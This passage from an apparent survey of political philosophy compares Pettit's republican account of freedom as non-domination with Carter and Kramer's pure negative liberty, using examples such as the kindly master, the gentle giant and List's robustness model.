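Berlin's argument has the same structure. He supposes, with Hobbes, that A is free as long as B does not block the option she prefers, then rejects this because she could then free herself by changing her preferences. Pettit calls Berlin's position unstable because he thinks Berlin's reason for going beyond Hobbes is also a reason for going beyond Berlin. If A must escape interference whichever option she prefers in order to be free, then she should also have to escape it whatever B prefers, and only a check on B's power could ensure that.

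In the numerical example, suppose A charms B so thoroughly that he would block y with probability 0.05 instead of 0.8. The sum over both options falls from 0.85 to 0.10, so on average 1.9 of the two options are now open to her. Her chance of actually suffering interference is 0.05, the same as when she gave up y. The sum is lower when she charms B because she would then almost certainly succeed if she tried y, whereas after merely giving it up she would probably fail. A probabilist counts this as a difference in freedom, but Pettit thinks that in both cases A has merely accommodated herself to B.

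The charm may not last, because B could be in a bad mood, find a new favourite, or notice that A is flattering him. If it fails, B will again block y with probability 0.8, and the sum will return to 0.85. If the probability of failure is q, the expected sum is 0.10 + 0.75q, which is 0.25 if the charm fails one time in five and 0.1075 if it fails one time in a hundred. A probabilist can therefore agree that flattering a moody tyrant does not achieve much.

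### Does ingratiation fail to free people, or is it only costly and fragile?

The argument depends on the fifth step. A probabilist can explain some of the step's appeal by saying that charm is unreliable, which the value of q reflects. Charm also places demands on A, who has to laugh at B's jokes and hide her opinions, and Carter and Kramer would answer that she is still unfree to do y without also pleasing B. Pettit needs a further reason for the step, which is that B still has power over A.

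We can test this by removing the burden and the unreliability of ingratiation. Suppose that B likes A as soon as he meets her, without her doing anything to bring this about, and will never stop liking her. His power is unchanged, but A has not ingratiated herself with anyone, so her case is now like that of the kindly master's slave. Anyone who already thought the slave was unfree will say the same about A, but the example gives those who thought he was free no new reason to change their minds.

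It also matters how A wins B over. Suppose she persuades him with good arguments, rather than flattery or begging, that people should make their own choices. He keeps as much power as he would have after flattery. Yet it is much less absurd to say that she made herself freer by persuading him than by flattering him. If B's remaining power were the whole reason for accepting the fifth step, argument and flattery should seem equally hopeless ways of becoming free. We probably resist saying that flattery frees people partly because it is humiliating.

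Pettit could answer that even if B is persuaded, he has only given A his permission, and that people who change a ruler's mind usually want a law as well. They do, but a probabilist can explain this too, since the ruler may change his mind again and his successor may not share his views.

The parallel with Berlin is weaker than it looks for another reason. If A adapts, the obstacle remains, and B would still stop her eight times in ten if she tried y, whereas charming B mostly removes the obstacle, so that she would succeed nineteen times in twenty. Berlin could consistently say that a door is no more open because somebody has stopped wanting to go through it, but that a doorkeeper who has changed his mind has opened it. He would have to give up this position only if he accepted the broader principle that nobody becomes free by accommodating herself to someone else's power, and his argument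 about the contented prisoner does not depend on that principle.

Pettit's point can be put more persuasively. If A's freedom should not depend on what she happens to want, it is not obvious why it should depend on what B happens to want. The liberal answer is that B's wishes determine what would happen to A if she tried each option, while her own wishes determine only which option she tries. If freedom is a matter of what other people would do to us, it is reasonable to count B's wishes and not A's.

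So the argument about ingratiation shows only that charm is usually a bad way to gain freedom. To conclude that charm never works, we must already accept that uncontrolled power makes people unfree even when its holder would not use it.

### The limits of a master's kindness

Goldwater questions whether anyone could charm a master so completely. He asks whether even a kindly master would let his slave take a job elsewhere, keep his children from being auctioned, or stop being a slave. If the master would not, he interferes after all, and if he would, Goldwater says, the slave is no longer a slave. We can imagine a slave who suffers no interference only by supposing that he does not want these things. On this view, Pettit's lucky slave is Berlin's contented prisoner again, lucky partly because he wants only what his master allows.

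To add this to the numerical example, let z be leaving B's household for good, and suppose that B would certainly prevent it. On average, he would then block 1.85 of A's three options before she charms him and 1.10 afterwards. Her charm gains her a good deal of freedom within the household, but not the freedom to leave. A probabilist who counts the option of leaving can explain why such a person is still very unfree.

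Goldwater adds that the law forbids slaves to do many things whatever their masters say. This was true of slavery as it actually existed, and it makes the lucky slave a poor test case, because the state interferes with him even if his master does not.

But it does not remove the problem. A master who would free his slave on request still owns him until the slave asks. An employer who may dismiss her workers at will can let them say what they like and leave when they like, and there may be no law against either. Goldwater has shown that complete non-interference is rarer than republicans suggest, but not that a person with uncontrolled power must always interfere.

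### Control by watching and standing ready

Pettit also argues that B can control what A does without interfering, by watching and standing ready to step in if A does something B dislikes. He calls this invigilation, after the supervision of exams. For example, a driving instructor with a second set of pedals never touches them if the lesson goes well, but the learner still drives only where and how the instructor allows.

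In the numerical example, B wants A to choose x. Without him, A would do y one time in ten. With B watching, she does y only one time in fifty, because she still tries it one time in ten but he blocks four attempts out of five. If she knows that he is watching, she may stop trying, and then he would interfere even less. Measuring his control by how often he interferes would therefore give a lower result the more his presence deterred her.

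This is a strong objection to measuring unfreedom by the 0.125 chance that A actually suffers interference. But the sum of 0.85 already includes B's readiness to block y, whether or not A tries it. Carter and Kramer would call this subjunctive prevention. So B can control A by watching, without interfering, but this control still involves a probability that B would interfere if A stepped out of line.

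The kindly master differs from the instructor because there may be nothing he is waiting to prevent. If he would let his slave do either x or y, he could still decide to block one, but he does not stand ready to do so as the instructor stands ready to brake. Pettit would still say that the slave is under the master's control. In another 2008 essay, which Markoc quotes, Pettit wrote that anyone exposed to a man with a lash suffers "the evil of alien control", however likely or unlikely the man is to use it.

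A probabilist will reply that the man with the lash and the driving instructor control people because they would act if their subjects displeased them. Someone who could act but never would does not seem to guide anybody's behaviour. If he owns a slave, the slave may still have no right to be left alone, and that may be a serious wrong. But control by watching does not explain that wrong, because a master who would allow everything has no reason to watch.

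### Bounded probabilism

Pettit's position is a bounded probabilism rather than an extreme possibilism. He held that what existing agents are able to do to us counts in full, however unlikely they are to do it, but he accepted that we should discount powers nobody has yet by the probability that somebody will acquire them.

We can separate the probability that someone has a power from the probability that they would use it. Suppose a factory owner may dismiss her workers at will, but there is only a 0.1% chance that she would dismiss a worker for speaking at a meeting. There is also a 50% chance that she will sell the factory to a rival, who would have the same power and an 80% chance of using it against the speaker.

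A probabilist gives the present owner's power a weight of 0.001 and the rival's a weight of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. On this reading of Pettit, the present owner's power has a weight of 1 because it exists, and the rival's has a weight of 0.5 because there is an even chance that it will exist. The probability that either would use their power doesn't affect these weights. Pettit could still advise the worker to worry more about the rival, since he treats the chance of interference as a separate ground for concern.

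Markoc is not quite right to dismiss bounded probabilism as a cautious, low-risk version of the old possibilism. A possibilist would count in full the power the rival may never have, while Pettit discounts it. Nor is Pettit being cautious about the present owner, since he thinks that being in her power is already a loss, not merely a risk of one.

Markoc is more convincing when he doubts that a state could remove people's powers. A law against assault threatens people with punishment but leaves them able to hit their neighbours. If punishment matters only because it makes assault less likely, Pettit's remedy works by changing probabilities. Pettit can answer that the law replaces one option with another, since someone who could once hit his neighbour with impunity can now only hit him and go to prison.

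This answer fits Pettit's definition of interference, on which a penalty also replaces an option. But it depends on whether the police would catch the attacker. If they catch one attacker in a hundred, the others hit people with impunity. It seems Pettit must consider how likely the law is to work, even if he can ignore how likely the neighbour is to be violent.

The line between existing and potential powers is also hard to draw. A man who hates his neighbour and keeps a loaded gun in a drawer is able to shoot him. Another man has no gun, but could buy one at a shop ten minutes away. If we say the second man already has the power to shoot his neighbour, then almost everybody has enormous power over everybody else, and Pettit would have to count it all in full wherever the law did not check it. If we say his power is only potential, then whether we count it in full or discount it depends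 on a walk to the shop.

### Agents and objects of prediction

Pettit closes by appealing to how we see one another. When we treat people as agents, we regard what they do as up to them. Meteorologists may calculate the chance of rain because the weather does not decide anything, but to treat a person's choice in the same way is to see her as an object of prediction. If we see B as an agent, whether B leaves A alone is still up to B, even when we forecast that B will.

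The probability of interference leaves out the relationship between a person who has to ask permission and the person she asks. She has no such relationship with a bridge that may or may not hold. Even if he always agrees, she can thank him or resent him, and he can remind her that he might have refused.

It is less clear that we stop treating people as agents when we predict what they will do. Someone who lends money to an honest friend may be certain of being repaid because she knows how the friend makes decisions. Predicting that a good person will act well can be a way of respecting her. The people who design institutions also have to predict how officials and employers will behave, and they can do so while still treating them as agents.

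The appeal to agency also fails to support the boundary that Pettit needs. The present factory owner chooses whether to use her power, but she also chooses whether to sell, and her rival chooses whether to buy. The man without a gun chooses whether to get one. If we should not discount what agents may do by how likely they are to do it, we should not discount these choices either. Many potential powers would then count in full, including those that people would have if they formed a coalition.

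A better reason for the boundary is that someone who already has a power needs only to decide to use it. This fits the ordinary idea of being at another person's mercy, and it explains why the gun in the drawer seems worse than the gun in the shop. But a probabilist can explain that too, since a man who has to walk to a shop has time to change his mind and so is less likely to shoot.

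## 2008 to 2012: whether the two accounts ever judge a case differently

In 2008 Cécile Laborde and John Maynor published *Republicanism and Political Theory*, a volume in which the two sides debated whether the difference between republican and pure negative freedom ever matters when we judge how free somebody is. Kramer's "Liberty and Domination" and Carter's "How Are Power and Unfreedom Related?" defended pure negative liberty, and chapters by Skinner and Pettit followed.

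### Carter's thesis and what it assumes

Carter compared a person who defines freedom as republicans do with one who defines it as the absence of prevention. According to his equivalent-judgments thesis, they would give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, whether a person has lost freedom, and how much freedom different members of a society have. He complained that republicans had adopted a crude idea of negative liberty from some liberals and then rejected negative liberty because of it. He did not object to republican policies, or infer from his thesis that we should prefer one definition to the other.

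The thesis cannot be extended to single actions. Suppose a slave walks to the river while his master watches and does nothing. On the pure negative account, the slave was free to take the walk because he took it. Moen explains that Pettit and Skinner put status before action, so that only a free person can act freely. On their view, the slave was unfree to take the walk even while he was taking it. Pettit keeps this order of priority in his recent work and traces it to the Romans, who used *liber* to describe a free person rather than a free choice. Carter can accept this disagreement as long as the two sides agree about how free people are overall.

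The argument for such agreement has roughly three premises:

1. A person's overall freedom depends on how many combinations of actions are open to them, allowing for the probability that someone would prevent each one.
2. Someone with uncontrolled power over a person is more likely to prevent some of these combinations than someone without it.
3. The checks on power that republicans recommend make prevention less likely.

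If all three are true, people under domination will usually have less overall freedom than others, and republican reforms will usually give them more.

Most of the doubts concern the second premise. In a passage Goldwater quotes, Carter writes that the probability of constraint is "always greater" for people under domination, but he adds that this is an empirical fact and holds only if other things are equal. Two real people usually differ in other ways that affect this probability.

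Suppose a mild master could block any of ten things his slave might do, but there is only a 2 per cent chance that he would block each. A harsh employer could block only three of the ten things her servant might do, but there is a 50 per cent chance that she would block each. On average the master would block 0.2 of the slave's actions and the employer 1.5 of the servant's. The slave is freer on Carter's measure, but Pettit would say he is more dominated, because the master has power over far more of his life. Carter could answer that people with that much power are seldom so restrained. He may well be right, but the thesis would then be a generalisation about masters and employers that could have exceptions.

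### The combination that flattery does not restore

Pettit thought the two accounts judge cases differently when people flatter the powerful. He argued that if freedom is non-interference, a slave can make himself free by charming his master, which is absurd. Moen reports that in his 2008 chapter, Pettit described the problem as a change in the slave's options, because the slave can now do y only if he keeps his master happy. Pettit believed that liberals could not recognize this difference.

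Carter and Kramer replied that they count exactly this difference. Someone who has to flatter in order to do y has lost one combination of actions, doing y without flattering. He has lost it before he flatters anyone, and flattering does not restore it.

In Kramer's example, a bully named Barry lets Ernest eat an apple only after a series of humiliations. Suppose Ernest can either grovel or keep his dignity in the morning, and either eat the apple or leave it in the afternoon. Without Barry, he would normally have four combinations. Barry prevents him from keeping his dignity and then eating the apple, which leaves three. If Ernest grovels and then eats, he is choosing one of those three, so groveling does not give him a fourth.

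Ernest has not gained a specific freedom either. Carter pictures such cases as a tree, with the actions a person must perform first as the trunk and the later action as a branch. Moen compares Ernest to someone who must work and save before buying a house. She is already free to buy it later, and it would be a mistake to say that saving makes her free to do so.

Moen concludes that ingratiation cannot increase a person's pure negative freedom. Pettit wrote in 2011 that the reply may lessen the difficulty for his opponents but does not remove it.

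The result depends on when we count Ernest's options. In the morning, three of the four combinations are open to him. By the afternoon, he can eat the apple or leave it if he has grovelled, but can only leave it if he hasn't. Counted from the afternoon, then, grovelling does seem to have left him with more freedom.

Carter and Kramer can answer that Barry will want more grovelling tomorrow. If Ernest faces the same choice every day for a month, he still lacks one combination in four on each of the remaining days, and this morning's flattery has gained him only this afternoon's apple. This answer works as long as the flattery has to continue, as it usually does. It fails if flattering Barry once wins him over for good, since Ernest then has every future combination that a person without a bully would have. Carter and Kramer can therefore use the lost combination to answer the case of the flatterer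 who has to keep flattering, but not the case of the person whose master has become kind unconditionally.

### The gentle giant

In 2008 Kramer returned to an example of this sort from *The Quality of Freedom*. A giant who lives near a village is strong enough to make himself its tyrant and interfere with the villagers whenever he pleases, and nobody could stop him. But he hates company, finds the thought of meddling in other people's affairs even more disgusting, and prefers to live alone in a cave. Kramer puts the probability that he will interfere at "effectively zero". The villagers leave him alone. They know what he could do, but they also know how unlikely he is to do it, so they live without fear of him.

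By Pettit's criteria the giant dominates the village, but Kramer denies that he significantly reduces anyone's overall liberty. Kramer (2010) explains in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* that only other people's actions or dispositions to act can make someone unfree. The giant has the strength to prevent the villagers from doing things but no disposition to do so. Unlike a slave, who adjusts his behaviour to suit his master, the villagers do not have to adjust theirs to suit the giant.

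Kramer adds that the recluse might have a lineage or talents that would bring him crowds of loyal followers if he allowed it, so he need not be physically strong. This version is closer to politics. A retired general who could raise an army but wants only a quiet life would be an example.

Skinner answered that the community is "wholly enslaved" if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity. Pettit similarly holds that a person with enough power over others dominates them whether he likes it or not. The disagreement with the liberals is about more than this case. Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* begins from the common intuition that some kinds of power over people may leave their freedom completely intact. Skinner and Pettit cannot accept this about any power that is both great and unchecked.

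Skinner's verdict is harder to accept here than in his historical examples. In the same volume he wrote that a slave's conduct merely reflects what the master is willing to tolerate. That fits a courtier who watches his words, but the villagers do not watch theirs. Skinner can still argue that dependence itself makes people unfree, whether or not it makes them cautious. Dependence is then the only ground for calling the villagers unfree, and anyone who doubts that it is enough will side with Kramer.

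A further difficulty for Pettit, as Moen points out, is that the villagers seem to pass his own eyeball test, since they have no good reason to fear the giant or defer to him. Pettit could reply that a villager who met the giant on the road would have a reason to be polite to him. But if politeness makes no difference to what the giant does, it is hard to say what that reason would be.

The two accounts also recommend different policies. Moen compares the village as it is with the same village after setting up institutions to restrain the giant. These institutions would take options away from the giant and from the villagers who must maintain them, and would give the villagers almost nothing in return.

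Suppose that 200 villagers each have 1,000 courses of action, and that the giant has a one in a million chance of turning tyrant and blocking them all. The expected loss for the whole village is 0.2 of a course. If restraining him requires one villager to stand guard, and this closes off 50 of the guard's courses, the remedy removes 250 times as much freedom as it could save in expectation. For Skinner, a guard who could really hold the giant to account would make all 200 villagers free, where before they were slaves.

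Kramer meant the example as an objection to republicanism, and in 2010 he called the republican analysis distortive. But the example counts against republicanism alone only if the two accounts disagree about it, so it is also an exception to Carter's thesis. Kramer concedes that such situations are rare. Carter can therefore still claim that the two accounts lead to very similar judgments in the world as we know it, which is close to his original claim.

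### Why the slave seems less free than the villagers

The giant and the kindly master each have enormous power over others that nobody can check, and the chance that either will use it is close to zero. Yet many people who readily call the slave unfree would hesitate to say the same of the villagers. If power and probability are the same in both cases, neither can explain why we react differently.

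The master, unlike the giant, owns another person. According to Moen, Fabian Wendt argued in 2011 that slavery is wrong because it denies people ownership of themselves. On this view, slavery is an injustice, but we cannot say that it necessarily makes people less free unless we build moral ideas into our definition of freedom.

Moen thinks Wendt is only partly right, because the law takes some freedoms away from every slave, whatever his master is like. He imagines a master who opposes slavery and keeps a slave only because someone worse would otherwise own him. The master would let him vote, stand for office or sign a contract, but officials would stop him from voting or standing, and would not let him sign a contract without his master's approval. A pure negative theorist can count all these as losses of freedom.

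They may not amount to much, however. Moen accepts that the slave of such a master could have more overall freedom than a desperately poor citizen. In that case, Carter and Kramer have to say that the slave is freer than the citizen, though they can add that slavery is a grave injustice in other ways. A republican who regards slavery as the clearest example of unfreedom cannot agree that the slave is freer.

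So the comparison with the giant counts against both sides. It suggests that the villagers are free, or nearly free, as Kramer says, but also that the probability of prevention leaves out something that matters a great deal in the case of the slave. Wendt would call it injustice, and the comparison does not show that it must be a loss of freedom.

### Is it enough that slaves are usually less free?

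Pettit thinks that slavery and unfreedom are necessarily connected, and he objects that Carter and Kramer make the connection contingent. Goldwater notes that, on their view, democracy also does more for freedom than fascism only contingently. In 2012, Ronen Shnayderman addressed the same general question of whether probability captures the republican intuition.

The objection is not a reason to reject probability as a measure. That poverty shortens people's lives is also a contingent fact, and this does not make life expectancy a bad measure of how long they live. The objection does matter if we want to explain what is wrong with the slave's position, because someone who thinks slavery would be just as bad under perfectly reliable masters cannot accept an explanation that appeals only to masters' unreliability. Carter's thesis was about judgments of how free people are, so he did not need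 to provide that explanation.

Harbour's *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) criticizes both sides. Its criticism of Pettit is a dilemma about people who regard their own domination as consistent with their best interests. An example would be a wife who sincerely believes that her husband should make all the important decisions. If Pettit says that the husband's power does not limit her freedom because it serves her interests as she sees them, then people could escape domination by learning to approve of it, much as Berlin's prisoner becomes free by learning to like his cell. If he says instead that she is mistaken about her interests, then someone who made her serve her true interests against her will would not be limiting her freedom, and Pettit would have to accept that people can be forced to be free, which he wants to avoid.

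The dilemma is based on Pettit's 1997 view that whether power is arbitrary depends on the interests of the person under it, and it is a serious problem for that view. It is less of a problem for his later view that power makes people unfree if they do not control it. The wife approves of her husband's authority but could not end it if she changed her mind, so Pettit can call her unfree without claiming to know her interests better than she does.

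Despite the dilemma, Harbour agrees with Pettit that a person can be dominated and still have negative liberty. Harbour concludes that neither the republican nor the pure negative account explains the liberty that people lose under domination. This conclusion goes further than the example of the giant because Harbour assumes that people lose liberty, while Wendt thinks they lose something else.

### Goldwater's attempt to dissolve the problem

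Other writers defended freedom as non-interference in these years, among them Gerald Lang in "Invigilating Republican Liberty" and Boudewijn de Bruin in "Liberal and Republican Freedom". Lang describes a kindly master who offers "little actual interference" but could interfere with every detail of the slave's life if he wanted to. Goldwater focuses on the word "little". Pettit had written that the slave might do whatever he likes and that the master might never interfere, but Lang, Carter and others describe the case more cautiously.

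In the cautious version, the slave still suffers some interference, perhaps in the choices that matter most, such as where to live or how to bring up his children. A defender of non-interference can then call him unfree without relying on Pettit's account. Only the extreme version is a problem for that view, and Goldwater considers that version impossible.

Goldwater thinks that Carter and Kramer conceded too much when they allowed that a slave could be free from actual interference. He blames an assumption, which people add to the theory, that interference happens only when somebody meets an obstacle. Without that assumption, we can say that the laws of slavery interfere all the time. A master's permission does not remove the legal obstacle, just as a Mafia boss's approval does not make anyone free to commit murder.

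Goldwater says the same about married women under the nineteenth-century law of coverture, which gave husbands broad authority over their wives. He thinks the accepted limits on how a banker's wife may live already interfere with Ibsen's Nora, however indulgent her husband is.

This would explain why we react differently to the slave and the villagers. Laws would stop the slave from doing many things, while nothing would stop the villagers from doing what they like. Goldwater's comparison between prison walls and prison guards supports the same explanation. Guards who surround a prisoner interfere with him as a wall does, even while he sits still, but guards who choose to let him go are like a wall with a hole in it. The giant never blocks anyone's way, so on this reasoning he does not interfere.

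But Goldwater also suggests that being subject to another person's will is a lasting state of interference. If that is right, the giant interferes with the whole village from inside his cave. Non-interference and non-domination would then mean much the same thing, and Pettit would be right about freedom and wrong only about what the word "interference" covers. To keep the two concepts distinct, Goldwater has to say that the giant does not interfere. He then reaches the same verdict as Kramer on any unchecked power that no law supports and whose holder would not use it.

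### Where the verdicts part

The giant has very great power but is very unlikely to interfere. The two accounts also disagree about the reverse case, such as a fair tax, where interference is very likely but the people taxed control the power that imposes it. The tax reduces a taxpayer's pure negative freedom, but Pettit denies that it makes her unfree.

The two accounts rank the villager and the taxpayer in opposite orders. Suppose that each has four combinations of actions. There is one chance in a million that the giant will block all of the villager's, so she can expect to keep 3.999996. There is a 90 per cent chance that the tax office will block one of the taxpayer's, so she can expect to keep 3.1. The villager is freer on Carter's measure, but by Pettit's criteria she is unfree and the taxpayer is free. Carter had expected the two sides to give similar answers about who is freer than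 whom.

Unlike the case of the giant, which may be rare, taxation occurs in every state. Carter's best defence is that taxes pay for courts and police, who prevent far more interference than the tax office causes. Moen has since argued that the institutions Pettit recommends do reduce interference overall. If so, the two sides can agree on which institutions to build even though they disagree about how much each tax bill reduces the payer's freedom. Carter's thesis is therefore more plausible as a claim about which societies are freer than as a claim about which individuals are freer.

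In 2011 Keith Dowding imagined two societies with the same constitution, regulations and enforcement. In the first, women continually have to go to court to make others respect their liberties, and in the second they rarely need to. Moen uses the example to test a formal version of republicanism, on which people are free if the law gives them the right protection. On that version, women in the two societies are equally free because they have the same legal protection. On the pure negative account, women in the second are freer because they can do what they want without first going to court. The pure negative verdict is surely better.

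Pettit can agree with it, because he counts social norms as well as laws among the safeguards of freedom. In the second society, people expect one another not to discriminate against women and think badly of anyone who does. A liberal will say that these norms protect women by making discrimination less likely, so Pettit has reached the right answer by taking probability into account. Pettit can reply that the norms would restrain even a man who came to want to discriminate, whereas nothing would restrain the giant if he grew tired of his cave.

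## 2012 to 2016: freedom as protection across many possible situations

Social norms would hold back a man who came to want to discriminate, but nothing would hold back the giant if he grew tired of his cave. Republicans call this a difference in robustness, meaning how far non-interference would survive changes in what the people concerned want. Pettit made robustness central to *On the People's Terms* (2012), but the philosopher Christian List had already worked out a mathematical version. List compared Pettit's account of freedom with one by the economist Amartya Sen in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Republican?* (2004), and took the comparison further in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2006).

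### Hobbes, Berlin and Pettit in one model

In List's model, a possible situation is one combination of everyone's preferences. Suppose A and B each rank three outcomes, without ties. Each has six possible rankings, so there are 36 possible situations. A constitution, in List's sense, is a rule that turns each combination of individual rankings into a single ranking for society, which determines what happens.

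A person is free to choose between x and y in a given situation if society ranks x above y when she prefers x, and y above x when she prefers y. She has this freedom robustly if this is true in every possible situation. Sen called such a person decisive between x and y. List calls her a "local dictator", because nobody else's wishes can change the result.

We can use the model to compare the three views in Pettit's table. Hobbes looks only at the actual situation and asks whether A gets what she prefers. Berlin keeps B's ranking fixed and lets A's vary, so he looks at six of the 36 situations. Pettit lets both rankings vary, so he looks at all 36.

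List's example is a slave called Henry, whose master lets him choose between x and y. Both options are in Henry's "capability set", which contains whatever is open to him as things stand. His "rights set" contains only what would stay open in every relevant situation. It does not include both options, because Henry would lose the choice if his master's goodwill ended.

List also compares two countries. In one, a benevolent dictator gives his subjects a wide range of resources and choices. The other is a poor republic whose citizens have fewer choices, but have them by right. The dictator's subjects have large capability sets and empty rights sets, while each citizen's two sets are the same. Republicans will prefer the republic. List thinks that liberals who cared only about freedom would have to prefer the dictatorship, and that any liberals who value legal protection must do so for some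 reason other than freedom.

Moen objects that this is unfair to Carter and Kramer. Their measure takes the chance of prevention into account, so they already have a reason to worry that the dictator's mood might change. But the dictator would have to be fairly unreliable before they preferred the republic.

### List's result

List showed that robust freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. His theorem adapts one that Sen published in 1970. If every combination of preferences is possible, no constitution can satisfy the Pareto principle and also give two people robust freedom, even over just one pair of outcomes each.

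Moen adapts Sen's example of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either A reads it, or B reads it, or nobody does. A has the right to decide between reading it herself and nobody's reading it, and B has the same right over his own reading. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- A: B reads it, A reads it, nobody reads it
- B: nobody reads it, B reads it, A reads it

A would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so society must rank "A reads it" above "nobody reads it". B would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "B reads it". Both would rather B read it than A, so by the Pareto principle society must rank "B reads it" above "A reads it". The ranking is circular, so whichever option society chooses, it must rank another one higher.

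The problem arises because B cares so much about what A reads. If he would rather she read the book than read it himself, they no longer both prefer his reading it to hers, and the circle disappears. List notes that tolerant or "non-meddlesome" preferences avoid the conflict in general. But this does not help republicans much, because robust freedom is supposed to hold whatever other people come to want.

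They could instead give up the Pareto principle. List thinks this is easy if the principle is only about economic efficiency. It is harder if the principle expresses respect for what everyone agrees on, since Pettit wants the state to track the interests people avow. In the example, though, little seems to be lost. A reads the book, although both would have preferred that B read it, and nobody forces B to read a book he dislikes. The theorem therefore shows that robust freedom requires giving something up, but leaves open whether people can have it.

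### Robustness and scope

List concluded that robustness trades off against what he called scope, the number of options open to a person. He compared a welfare state with a society that relies on private charity. If people are generous, the poor might have more options under charity, especially if taxes would discourage giving. But they would have those options only as long as others stayed generous.

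Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, uses "scope" for the range of interferences that a theory counts as making a person unfree, as this report does from here on. Carter and Kramer's theory has full scope because it counts every kind of prevention by other people. Pettit's scope is narrower because he leaves out interference that the affected person controls.

In this sense, full scope and full robustness cannot go together for everyone, and we can show this without the Pareto principle:

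1. With full robustness, A is free to do x only if nobody would prevent her in any possible situation.
2. In some possible situation, B wants to prevent her.
3. So something must stop B in that situation.
4. With full scope, whoever stops B makes him unfree to do what he wanted.

A theory of freedom can therefore require more protection only if some of the protective measures do not count as losses of freedom. For example, if we think freedom requires secure property, we cannot also count every fence and guard as making people unfree. Moen allows two exceptions, a dictator who has disabled everyone else and a castaway whom nobody can reach, but neither is a very useful model for a society.

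The proof is compatible with the positions of both Pettit and Carter and Kramer. Pettit gives up some scope to gain robustness, while Carter and Kramer keep full scope and treat protection as a way of giving people more freedom overall.

### Inaccessible, not merely improbable

In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit required that uncontrolled interference be "inaccessible" to other people. Moen explains in his thesis that this means it must be beyond their power, not just unlikely. Pettit thinks a low probability of interference is not enough because A could achieve it by charming B. Institutions must protect A from B however unlikely he would be to interfere without them.

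Suppose that A wants to do x and B could stop her without penalty. There is a 0.98 chance that B is friendly, a 0.015 chance that he is indifferent, and a 0.005 chance that he is hostile. He would stop her only if he were hostile, so the chance that he would interfere is

(0.98 × 0) + (0.015 × 0) + (0.005 × 1) = 0.005

For a probabilist, A has lost very little. For Pettit, she lacks robust non-interference because nothing would stop a hostile B.

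A could become safer either by having a guard who would stop a hostile B nineteen times out of twenty, or by charming B until the chance of his being hostile fell to 0.00025.

| | Chance that B is hostile | Chance that a hostile B would succeed | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Guard | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| Charm | 0.00025 | 1 | 0.00025 |

A probabilist looks at the last column, where the guard and the charm do equally well, while Pettit looks at the column before it, where the guard makes a great difference and the charm makes none. In a passage that List quotes, Pettit asks that A's chance of enjoying her options stay much the same whatever others want, and says this chance matters "independently of the degree to which the preference-variation is itself probable". A's chance of being able to do x is 1 if B is friendly or indifferent.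 If he is hostile, it is 0.95 with the guard and 0 with charm alone.

So Pettit still uses probability. He has to ask how likely B would be to succeed if B were hostile, because no guard is perfect, but he refuses to multiply that probability by the chance that B is hostile. On this reading, the two sides disagree only about whether to include the second probability.

Pettit requires only that B be unable to interfere without unacceptable consequences, not that he be physically unable to interfere. But if we let B's wishes vary without limit, we must include a B who doesn't mind prison, and the threat of punishment may not deter him. Pettit can say that even this B no longer interferes with impunity, but A might still feel that the law protects her only against people who fear prison.

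### Freedom as independence

In "Freedom as Independence" (2016), List and Laura Valentini kept Pettit's demand for robustness but dropped his exemption for interference that the people affected control. On their account, A is free to do x only if nobody prevents her from doing it and nobody has the power to. This is close to Skinner's position as Pettit reported it.

According to Moen's 2024 paper, List and Valentini wanted a definition of freedom to count every actual or possible constraint that needs justification, and to fit the way people ordinarily talk.

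They argue that Pettit's account fails on both counts when a democratic state imprisons someone convicted under a fair law. The prisoner can still ask the state to justify locking her up, and almost everyone would agree that she is unfree. They think the pure negative account fails for the slave of a kindly master. He can take a nap only because his master lets him, so they deny that he is free to take it.

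Moen points out that many people also think we are free to do whatever we actually do, and by that standard the slave was free to nap. Ordinary language therefore gives some support to both sides. The requirement about justification supports List and Valentini more strongly, since a slave can surely demand that his master justify owning him. But someone who agrees with Wendt that slavery is an injustice could accept this and still deny that every power in need of justification reduces freedom.

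List and Valentini's account has one clear advantage over Pettit's. Because they count all interference, they can say who is free without first deciding which laws are fair. Critics who think Pettit has built his political ideals into his definition of freedom cannot make the same complaint about theirs, at least on this point.

Moen replies, as Carter and Ronen Shnayderman had in 2019, that freedom as independence is impossible. Somebody must constrain B to protect A from B, and List and Valentini count every constraint as a source of unfreedom. Moen also does not think people could have this freedom to a lesser degree, since every gain in protection for one person constrains another.

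This shows that people can't all be free to do everything, including stopping others from doing things, but they can still all be free to do some things. If A and B each have a strong bolt on their own bedroom door, each can be free to take a nap, although neither is free to wake the other.

The objection has more force when A needs other people to protect her. She may be able to speak in the street only if the police hold back her opponents, and a police force strong enough to do that is also strong enough to silence her. Pettit can answer that citizens control the police. List and Valentini have given up that answer, so they must count the power of the police as another source of her unfreedom, even if the police never use it against her.

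### Is nearness a disguised probability?

Nobody can be protected in every possible situation, so defenders of robustness usually consider only "nearby" ones. If "nearby" means likely, their view is a probabilistic one with a cut-off. If we ignore situations with a probability below 0.01, for example, we ignore the one in which B is hostile, and A counts as free without a guard. By the same reasoning, the slave of a sufficiently kind master counts as free.

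To keep the two ideas apart, List measures robustness by the size of the class of situations in which a person has her freedom, whatever their probability. But that size depends on how we divide up the situations. In the example, B would interfere in one of three moods. If we divide friendliness into warm and merely polite, he would interfere in one of four, though nothing about him has changed. Counting moods also amounts to treating them as equally likely. We can compare sizes without counting only when one kind of protection works in every situation where another works, and in some others as well.

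Pettit offers little guidance on where the relevant range ends. In a footnote to his 2012 book, which Moen quotes, he says that it "is discernible only on an intuitive, context-sensitive basis".

### Similarity and the theory of knowledge

One answer is that a situation is near if it closely resembles the actual one. Philosophers who study what would have happened in other circumstances, above all David Lewis, compare possible situations by this kind of resemblance. The situation in which B is hostile may be near even if it is very unlikely, because only his mood has to change. List describes as nearby the situation in which Henry's master withdraws his goodwill.

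Theories of knowledge offer an analogy. Some philosophers, including Duncan Pritchard, hold that we know something only if we could not easily have been wrong. Suppose Ann has a ticket in a lottery with ten million tickets. If she concludes from the odds alone that she has lost, most people hesitate to say she knows it. If she reads the winning number in a reliable newspaper, they say she does know, even if the newspaper misprints one winning number in a million. Her second belief is more likely to be wrong than her first. But the first could more easily have been wrong, because a few balls only had to fall differently, while an error in the second would require something to go wrong at a careful newspaper.

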